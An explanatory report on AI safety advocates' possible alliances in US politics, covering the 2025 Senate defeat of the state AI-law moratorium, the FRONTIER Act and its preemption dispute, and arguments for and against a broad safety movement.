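# Coalitions between AI safety advocates and other constituencies

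## Who are the possible allies of AI safety?

AI safety advocates are people and organisations whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI. Many fear that companies will build systems more capable than any human and then lose control of them, which at worst could cause human extinction. They also fear large-scale misuse, such as a terrorist group designing a biological weapon with a model's help. AI ethics advocates are mainly concerned with the harm AI already does through discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Many people worry about both, but the two groups developed separately and have often been at odds.

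Most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to the whole human species, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026). So an alliance usually has to rest on a measure that people can support without fearing extinction.

The measures advocates seek apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Advocates usually want these companies to test models for dangerous abilities before release, report serious incidents, let outside auditors check their safety work, and be legally liable for damage their systems cause. New York's RAISE Act is a fairly modest example. According to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, it requires frontier developers to publish information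 about their safety protocols and disclose safety breaches.

Some advocates want limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute coordinated, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its signatories include more than 900 people and 313 organisations. Other advocates would rather keep the most responsible developers in the lead. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described this dispute a week after the November elections.

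### Why advocates need other people

A constituency is a group with shared interests that can bring votes, money, expertise or moral standing to a policy fight. AI safety advocates have money and expertise but very few votes. PauseAI, an activist group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, writes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a member of the European Parliament told the group she agreed with it but could not act without public support. The story is easy to believe, although PauseAI was arguing for its own usefulness.

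Public sympathy for AI safety is much easier to find than support that influences votes. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters accompanying the Pro-Human declaration, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. These results can both be right, because a voter may well support a ban when a pollster asks but not think about it on election day. Legislators notice which issues matter to voters on election day.

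### From expert advice to public politics

For about a decade, AI safety advocates hardly looked for a constituency. Rich technology donors instead spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions that the risk was serious, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, and the effort supplied staff to AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Advocates avoided publicity because they worried it would set off the race they hoped to prevent. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in the AI politics publication Transformer, concedes that this worry had some basis. Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) warned a wide readership about the risk, but it also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

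This method worked for a while. In 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models. That same year, President Biden signed an executive order with transparency rules for developers, and Britain founded an institute that recruited technical staff from leading laboratories to evaluate models. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024, with testing and transparency requirements that advocates inside regulatory bodies had championed. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in November 2025, counts these as real wins but describes how quickly they shrank. Donald Trump rescinded the order, and the EU prepared to weaken and delay its act. Meanwhile, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety protocols and yearly outside audits for only the largest models. Several frontier developers had fought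 the bill, though its supporters considered it moderate.

The AI industry then began putting money into elections. In August 2025, weeks after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. A private briefing is worth less to an official once the industry can fund a campaign to unseat them.

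Some AI safety advocates who had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction have turned to the public. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who did as much as anyone to shape the argument that AI could cause human extinction, published a book for general readers in 2025 and spoke with Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. Other groups hired online creators. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million.

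People who share AI safety advocates' views don't necessarily join their organizations or protests. Transformer estimated that a March 2026 protest against the AI race, outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. PauseAI claims thousands of supporters and volunteers across more than 15 countries, on a total budget of about $600,000 since 2023.

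AI entered mass politics mostly through the grievances of people outside the AI safety movement. Birnbaum and Allison's June 2026 report, *Data centres to deepfakes*, traced resentment of AI to the spread of data centers, electricity bills and the fear of losing work. By November, some speeches also raised the fear of extinction. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, in his victory speech, accused technology magnates of digging bunkers for themselves while creating an AI that "risks human extinction" (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, *Big Tech goes down with GOP*). It is harder to say how much any of this moved votes. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centers with helping to shape key races. Hiscott and Hendrycks are more careful, citing a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but noting that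 more voters said the same of other matters, such as corruption and the cost of living.

The policy writer Anton Leicht opposed the change from the start. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he attributed the new enthusiasm to political adversity and a shortage of recent wins. He thinks the field's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. Alex McCoy, who handles outreach to the left for the advocacy group Humans First, responds that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the result.

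### Kinds of coalition

A broad coalition is an alliance of groups that work together on many issues for different reasons. Bracy's *The Critics are Right* describes one led by TechEquity, a California advocacy organisation, with more than 40 left-leaning groups from labor, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and other fields. Members of such an alliance have to keep bargaining with one another and tolerate each other's priorities.

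An issue-specific coalition covers one bill or demand, and its members stay separate on everything else. Progressive and libertarian members of Congress have long had this kind of understanding on surveillance. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, hopes to extend it to AI, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026).

A blocking coalition needs even less agreement, because its members only have to agree to stop a measure and may want opposite things in its place. This makes it the easiest kind of coalition to assemble, but poorly suited to writing a law.

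The Pro-Human declaration is hard to classify. Its signatories range from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations, but signing its 33 principles does not commit them to supporting any bill. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, supported the "spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement. That statement lists eight policies, including collective bargaining, copyright protection and limits on harmful uses of AI at work, but none concerns superintelligence.

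### What each side can offer

Advocates can explain what a model can do, draft a testing rule that an engineer could follow, and supply witnesses whom legislators take seriously. They also have donors. The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as Justen explains in *A guide to the AI tribes*. Anthropic, a frontier developer, gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. Not every ally likes the source of that money. An adviser at Demand Progress Action, which campaigns to reform election finance, told The New Republic that he would prefer that no such groups existed, but that if they must, he would rather have some of the money supporting regulation.

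Expertise and money are weaker political assets than votes. Leicht makes this point in *The Devil You Know* about the technology investors and executives around Trump. They supplied talent, commercial ties and campaign funds, and in return they got a large say over policies that few voters were watching. The Christian right and the populists who campaign on jobs bring voters in states that Republicans need, which makes them much harder for a president to ignore. AI safety advocates have roughly the same kind of assets as the investors, so they should have the same weakness, especially now that voters are watching.

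Other groups can fill this gap. Unions have members, and local campaigns against data centers have people willing to attend planning meetings. Churches and parents' organisations have moral standing that a research institute lacks; Pope Leo XIV's 43,000-word text on AI reached people who will never read a technical report. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said Trump should listen to the child-safety movement, religious Americans and workers if he wants an AI policy that his voters embrace. McCoy adds that organisers on the left build campaigns around the people a problem hits hardest because those people will fight hardest.

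Humans First says it represents Trump's base and conservatives generally, but that claim doesn't show how many of them support it. People familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had any access or influence in the White House. The group may still have followers, since an administration may snub an organisation with real support, but a prospective partner would want to see membership figures or votes before giving anything up for an alliance.

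The price differs from group to group, because each wants something from AI policy that advocates may not.

| Constituency | Main concern | Demand it shares with AI safety advocates | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics advocates | Discrimination, surveillance and exploitation today | Independent audits | Extinction talk that crowds out present harm |
| Unions | Job loss and control over work | Human authority over AI decisions | Workplace rules ahead of catastrophic risk |
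| Artists | Use of their work without consent or pay | Openness about how companies train models | Copyright claims that leave dangerous abilities alone |
| Child-safety groups | Manipulation and self-harm | Testing before release | Rules for chatbots only |
| Religious groups | Human dignity, family and faith | Human control of AI | Distrust of the field's utilitarian roots |
| National security community | Foreign rivals and AI-assisted attacks | Tests for weapons and hacking abilities | Racing China instead of slowing down |
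| Critics of Big Tech | Concentrated corporate power | Legal liability for developers | Safety groups' ties to AI companies |
| Civil-liberties groups | Surveillance and free speech | Public disclosure by developers | Monitoring of users |
| Open-source developers | Control of AI by a few firms | Access for outside researchers | Limits on freely downloadable models |
| Opponents of data centers | Power bills, water and land | Slower growth of computing capacity | Local bans that move construction elsewhere |
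| International campaigners | Dangers that cross borders | Binding limits on the riskiest AI | Slow treaties against short deadlines |

### Six factions

Kate Gage, executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, sorts American AI politics by faction instead of by interest group. Her six factions in *The AI factions* (2026) are the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The three that spent heavily on the midterms differ in their beliefs and sources of money.

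The Tech Right, whose donors include venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should displace state laws. AI Safety wants binding rules for frontier developers and wants both parties to take up the issue. Much of its money comes from Anthropic and its employees. The AI Populists object to who controls AI, not to the technology itself. They draw on technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and they try to make the industry's money so politically damaging that candidates refuse it.

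Gage describes the remaining factions more by their roles. AI Ethics has influence but spends no money on politics. In the 2026 elections, MAGA Populists were the voters who turned against data centers and the Republican candidates whom both safety groups and the industry courted. Pragmatists shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

The scheme is useful because it separates groups that the usual two-sided division combines. A widely used tracker of campaign money labels committees "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety". The second label covers both AI Safety and the AI Populists, although AI Safety takes money from an AI company and the AI Populists want voters to punish candidates who take such money. The scheme also separates Trump's populist supporters from his technology donors. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the same split, with Bannon and Tucker Carlson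 on one side and Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen on the other.

Still, it is one organisation's classification, and others divide the field differently. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, for example, identifies three. Gage's factions also don't correspond exactly to constituencies. Teachers' unions appear as funders of the AI Populists, while churches have no faction of their own. People in the same political camp may also disagree. Jackson (2026), in *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI*, describes an April 2026 conference of organisers who mostly oppose the technology industry's power, where some wanted a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control and others thought the technology was beyond redemption.

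## How was the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws defeated?

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI to President Trump's budget bill. Congress has preempted, or overridden, state law many times, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that it usually leaves states some authority over the same policy area. The House ban covered nearly all state regulation of AI and set no federal rules in its place. The Markup, an investigative technology news site, counted 20 existing laws at risk in California alone, plus 30 proposals before the state's legislature.

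Supporters of the moratorium argued that differing state laws would slow American companies and help China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. The moratorium's opponents agreed on little besides opposing it, so the fight is a good test of what a blocking coalition can do.

### From the House bill to the Senate vote

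The House passed the ban, but the Senate's rules didn't allow it in that form. Republicans were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions out of such a bill if they are mainly about something other than the budget. So Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal funding. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that under the committee's June 5 text, states that regulated AI models could lose access to $500 million in new funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this after the committee made clear that states would not risk losing money from the existing $42 billion broadband fund.

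Legislators in all 50 states, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium. The figure of 40 comes from Inside Privacy, the blog where the law firm Covington followed the provision through the Senate, though the number is sometimes given as 44. In a letter published by the Republican Governors Association, the governors praised Trump's bill as a whole and asked the party's leaders in Congress to remove "one small portion" of it, the moratorium. A Republican senator could therefore oppose the moratorium without seeming to oppose the president.

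Four Republican senators had objected publicly from the beginning, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. One was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to preserve state laws protecting children and recording artists. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted general laws on matters such as online child safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. The last exemption was meant to cover Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of artists' voices.

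But the exemption applied only to laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A law against chatbots that encourage self-harm would burden chatbots more than other products, so a company could have argued in court that the exemption didn't cover it. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, warned that the wording would cause litigation and fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who favoured the moratorium, thought the broader exemption made those laws safer.

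Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. On Monday night she joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, in sponsoring an amendment to remove the whole provision. In her floor speech she complained that Congress had failed for years to pass laws on online privacy and deepfakes, while the states had acted. The Senate voted 99 to 1 for the amendment after 4 a.m. on July 1, 2025, with Cruz in favor. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who also opposed the wider budget bill, voted against it.

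### Who deserves the credit?

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats. If every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, four Republicans would make a majority of 51. Once the compromise satisfied Blackburn, the total fell to 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. This count is rough, since other Republicans might have changed their minds after studying the new wording. But it fits The Markup's judgment that a few Republican defections were enough, given the party's slim majority and the united Democrats.

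It's harder to establish what persuaded the rebels. The Consumer Federation of America, in *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate*, credited a "massive coalition" from both parties. Its own members were among those who called their senators, so it had reason to emphasize such pressure. Cruz also blamed outside pressure, naming China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups. He also had a motive to do so, and Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, noted that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed him. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who led the Republican governors' letter, credited Blackburn.

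The Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals all opposed the moratorium. The Markup lists them to show the range of the opposition, but doesn't attribute any senator's vote to them. Parents whose children had died after harm online made a more personal appeal. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products without accountability.

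AI safety advocates took part, though apparently in a supporting role. Brown and O'Brien include them among the critics who called the ban a gift to industry, but news reports often use "AI safety" to include child safety, so the phrase may cover more than the groups worried about catastrophe. The warning from the Institute for Law and AI is a clearer example of the expertise specialists can contribute. Blackburn cited problems with the language when she withdrew, but there's no evidence that the institute's analysis persuaded her. Steve Bannon's part is even less clear, since Brown and O'Brien, Andrews, Reason and The Markup don't mention him in their accounts of the vote.

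Republican governors and advocates for children and musicians probably mattered most, because they had influence with the few senators whose votes were uncertain. Unions and civil-rights groups mostly had influence with Democrats, who already opposed the ban. These groups may have helped keep the Democrats united, which also mattered. According to Reason, Blackburn explained her opposition by saying that the provision could let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives," and she did not cite catastrophic risk.

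### Why 99 votes did not mean 99 allies

Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the 99-1 vote suggests. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, read the vote as proof that unregulated AI was unpopular in both parties, according to Gross (2025), *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*. But Cruz said that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it, and Jim Steyer of the children's group Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, also said that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. If they were right, many of the 99 would have accepted a five-year pause the day before. Once the moratorium was going to lose, its supporters had little to gain from defending it in public, and their leaders had a budget bill to finish before morning.

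The moratorium's real opponents wanted different things afterwards. Cantwell said that removing it gave the Senate time to write a national framework. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had threatened to vote against the final bill if the moratorium returned, celebrated that federalism had survived. Consumer groups wanted more state laws. Some senators who voted to remove the moratorium still wanted preemption in another form, and in the House, Energy and Commerce chair Brett Guthrie promised to keep working for it.

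The coalition's members also didn't have to agree on which state rules they preferred, because every state kept its own if Congress did nothing. Passing a federal law is harder because its supporters have to agree on who it covers, what it requires, who enforces it and which state powers it removes. They then need the approval of both chambers and, normally, the president's signature. Any group that prefers the state laws can withhold its support.

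### Did the alliance last?

The coalition held well enough to resist the next attempt. On November 20, 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) reported that the text still wasn't public four days later. *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules* (Justin) reported that Sanders again objected, along with Republican governors Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida. The effort did not produce a law.

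Trump turned to executive power, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11. It told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, much as Cruz had proposed. The associations representing state legislatures, cities, mayors and state technology officers responded with NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order*, which defended bipartisan state work on issues such as child protection, fraud and privacy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to cancel state laws.

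A state can back down before a court decides whether EPIC is right about the law. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that Colorado rewrote the act before any ruling. In May 2026 its governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements.

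The White House also sent Congress a legislative framework on March 20, 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In it, the White House tried to meet several of the previous summer's objections. According to the National Law Review, states would keep their general laws, including protections for children and consumers, as well as their zoning power over AI infrastructure and control of their own use of AI, but they would lose the power to regulate AI development. For performers, the White House suggested a federal approach to unauthorised digital copies, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*.

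Cruz had tried to win over one senator with exemptions, and the White House now offered something to several constituencies at once. For AI safety advocates, this approach is the most serious threat to the alliance, because parents, musicians and local opponents of data centers can each get their own exemption while rules on how companies build dangerous models are left to the federal government.

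### Who would trade state laws for federal ones?

The first detailed offer came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but not how people use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have federal duties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the sections on frontier AI borrowed heavily from laws in California and New York and from a similar Illinois bill. The main duties would also expire after three years.

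The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the attempt but wanted states to keep the lead. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, strongly opposed the draft. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They expected the industry to "weaponize such a provision in court," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier AI bill had died that year after the White House opposed it.

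Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, with two more sponsors from each party. It would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties would grow with a company's revenue and spending on AI. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety plan, undergo a yearly audit and report serious incidents. The largest would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier with continuing access to their records. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model's development or release.

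These powers are stronger than those in the state laws on frontier models, and in some ways they are close to what AI safety advocates have been asking for. But Section 9 would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses and people that use AI. So most of the groups that fought the 2025 moratorium would give up little, while AI safety advocates would exchange their main state victories for a federal law.

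Some would accept this. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations that praised the bill. In the release, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy admired the speed of the revision and its "new teeth." But praising the bill doesn't necessarily mean supporting every clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called the bill an improvement but objected to the preemption. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it also complained that whistleblowers had no channel for reporting violations.

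*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on a forum that AI safety advocates use, raises a more technical objection. Courts might strike down the federal transparency duties, for example on free-speech grounds, but leave the preemption in place. States would then be unable to regulate, and there would be no federal rule either. The analysis suggests a one-sentence fix that would void both parts if a court struck down either. Anyone willing to trade preemption for transparency duties could reasonably ask for this, and a sponsor who intends that trade would have no obvious reason to refuse.

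Some supporters of preemption want to pause state laws before Congress has written a federal framework. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* asks for a temporary pause to give Congress time to write one. AI safety advocates would then be giving up existing state laws in exchange for federal ones that might never pass.

### The floor

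The November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers, improved the bargaining position of those who wanted to keep state laws. On November 19, Trahan released a new summary that replaced her bill's preemption clause with floor preemption, under which the federal law displaces weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in force. The change matters most to California. A day earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had presented an 85-page plan for stricter rules on frontier AI, including wider disclosure of incidents in which developers lose control of a model and checks on the quality of auditors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Section 9 as introduced would block such new duties, while a floor would allow them if they were stricter than the federal rules.

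A floor makes the bill easier for state lawmakers and civil-liberties groups to support, but it removes much of what industry wanted from it. Companies would still face different rules in different states, and courts or officials would have to decide which state laws are "more protective." By December 1, Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats alone can pass a bill through the House, but Trump has asked for nearly the opposite kind of law and can veto this one.

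On November 22, the National Governors Association took a position between the two sides, releasing principles from a council led by two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Cox and Mike Braun of Indiana. The federal government would handle the national and international risks of developing AI, while states would protect residents and govern its use (Stanciuc 2026, *‘Humans must stay in control’*). The principles also call for independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious incidents.

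This endorsement is useful to AI safety advocates because the governors back two of their main demands, but it doesn't promise to defend state frontier laws. The governors distinguish between developing AI and using it, much as the original FRONTIER Act does, and they could presumably accept federal control of frontier rules if they kept their authority over workers, consumers and children. They did warn Congress to be careful about overriding state laws, and said they would judge any preemption by their existing principles of federalism.

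Obernolte said the same day that a bipartisan measure could still pass before the end of the year, according to *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026), a report in the conservative outlet Townhall. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 panel in Washington where speakers were less hopeful. Fiefia was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he opposed broad preemption and called three years "a lifetime in AI." EPIC's director, Alan Butler, would accept a national law that matched the strongest state protections. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for technology companies, wanted one standard for all 50 states. He expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive, and neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year.

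## What does a broad coalition gain and cost?

The groups that stopped the 2025 moratorium didn't have to agree on what should replace it, but groups that want to pass a law have to agree on its contents. AI safety advocates disagree about how many partners to include in that kind of coalition. Each partner may add votes, but it also has its own demands and may embarrass the others.

### The case against a mass movement

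In September 2025, Leicht argued against building an AI safety movement, pointing to a problem most movements don't have. Nobody knows yet which laws would make advanced AI safe, and the best guess changes with factors such as how good Chinese models are and how much computing power companies spend on running models instead of training them. Leicht thinks a movement formed around a training limit of about 10²⁵ computing operations would already have an unworkable demand. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times higher. Experts can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but people who marched for it may feel betrayed.

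Leicht compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different reasons behind a single demand. The alliance didn't carry over to other issues after it won. He saw no comparable demand in AI safety, where advocates were mostly seeking modest laws, such as whistleblower protections, that were unlikely to excite the public. A ban on superintelligence is simple enough to unite a coalition, but many people in the field don't want one.

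A movement can change its demands more easily if its members can see whether the problem is shrinking. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because anyone could count the deaths. No such count exists for the risk of human extinction, and some apparent victories may be misleading. For example, if companies stop releasing their most advanced models but keep using them internally, the public might think the danger has fallen when it is growing.

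Leicht expects more popular causes to take over a broad AI safety movement. Its organisers would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or large corporations, and those people would keep their own priorities. A politician could then satisfy the movement with almost any law that regulates AI, including one that does nothing about catastrophic risk.

Leicht also fears that building a movement would discredit the public support that already exists. He thinks the moratorium failed partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year setting up populist groups, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the angry phone calls as astroturf, a paid campaign made to look spontaneous. Some supporters of movement-building answer that votes count no matter who organised them. Leicht replies that politicians treat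 an activist group as a sign of what millions of others think, rather than chasing its few thousand members, and that a group assembled by donors is a much weaker sign.

His alternative is a collection of narrow organisations that each speak for a particular group or issue. He praises Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress by campaigning against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Leicht, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, goes further and recommends that some groups be openly Republican and others close to labor, that neutral experts stay out of campaigning, and that these organisations sometimes disagree in public. Then, if one fails or causes a scandal, the others can credibly say they had nothing to do with it. He thinks that when SB 1047 failed, most safety organisations suffered for a risk that only some of them had chosen to take.

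Funding is the weak point of this plan, as Leicht partly admits. A few donors fund most of the field. If the same donors paid for a conservative group, a labor group and a youth group, a hostile journalist could describe all three as fronts for a single movement. That charge might sound worse than it would against a movement that used its own name. Leicht hopes that specialised groups would attract new donors, and insists that the differences between the groups must be sincere.

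### The case for breadth

Alex McCoy of Humans First thinks AI safety advocates are avoiding politics. He told Transformer that their cause will never match the industry's money and influence unless they join with constituencies that have power of their own. He thinks people will turn out in large numbers over jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, which he calls symptoms. The underlying problem, in his view, is a small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody and want to concentrate enormous power in their companies. On this view, someone protesting against a data center and someone afraid of superintelligence have the same opponent.

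John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, says extinction is his main concern but that advocates must take "side roads" to raise the subject. He would approach an Ohio family through the father's unease about AI at his office, the data center behind the neighborhood school, or the teenager's use of ChatGPT. He also wants ordinary people to make the case in their own communities, because an expert from San Francisco sounds like a stranger.

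The Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey, in which existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns, is the best evidence for starting with other issues. Transformer reports that existential risk came last in every demographic group, while cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked relatively high. The survey also found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, though few women work in AI safety, especially in technical roles. Someone could rank extinction last and still fear it, but the ranking suggests that a campaign that talks only about extinction starts with the issue that the fewest people put first.

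*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case for leading with nearer harms. It cites polls in which 89% of Britons wanted an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers and 80% of Americans wanted rules for safety and data security even if that slowed development. But Leicht could use the same polls, since they show wide support for regulation before anyone has built a movement.

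The two sides disagree about whether people who join over a nearer problem will later support limits on the most dangerous AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career attacking billionaires, did support them. In September 2026 he promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. His case fits McCoy's theory, but it fits the older strategy of persuading powerful people just as well, because he had also met Yudkowsky and Soares in person.

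*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* accepts that advocates need politics for matters that are part of their mission, such as licensing, treaties and control of computing power. It describes opinions on immigration, feminism or the Middle East as "hobby politics" and warns that each one reduces advocates' credibility with people who disagree. That is sensible advice for an organisation's own statements but less helpful in a coalition, because what looks like a hobby to one member may be another's main purpose. An AI researcher may see collective bargaining that way, for example, though it is the reason a union exists.

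### A worked example

Invented numbers can show what the argument depends on. Suppose AI safety advocates, working alone, write a bill that requires outside tests of the most capable models and lets a regulator stop a dangerous release. If its safety content scores 100 points and it has a 10% chance of passing, its expected value is 10 points.

Now suppose advocates bring in unions and children's groups, which triples the chance of passage to 30%. In return, the bill assigns half the regulator's staff to workplace complaints and chatbots and drops the power to stop a release, leaving 50 points of safety content. The expected value is 30% of 50, or 15 points, so the broad coalition does better. Because the chance of passage tripled, advocates would still come out ahead if the safety content fell to just over a third of its original level.

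The comparison so far leaves out reputation. Suppose the same advocates also advise agencies and legislators privately, and that this work is worth 20 points as long as officials regard them as neutral experts. If the coalition makes some officials stop listening and the advice loses 30% of its value, or 6 points, the coalition becomes the worse option.

| Invented figures | Narrow coalition | Broad coalition |
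|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bill passes | 10% | 30% |
| Safety content if it passes | 100 | 50 |
| Expected value of the bill | 10 | 15 |
| Value of private expert advice | 20 | 14 |
| Total | 30 | 29 |

The broad coalition gained 5 points on the bill and lost 6 elsewhere. With these figures, it has a net loss whenever the advice loses more than a quarter of its value. Advocates have much less to lose if nobody in government wants their expertise, which may be why the broad strategy became more attractive after 2024.

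The example is too simple in at least two ways. It leaves out a law's effect on future bills, which might matter more than anything in the table. A weak law can make legislators feel that they have dealt with AI, or it can create an agency that later gains stronger powers. A bill's safety content can also be negative. A federal bill that overrides strong state rules and puts little in their place would leave advocates worse off for having helped it pass.

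### What did people sign in the Pro-Human declaration?

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is the biggest attempt so far to unite these groups. Participants wrote it in several workshops and ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans, according to the Future of Life Institute's launch announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The institute published the declaration on March 4, 2026. Supporters at the launch included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The published text has 33 principles, though Dawn and some other outlets reported 34.

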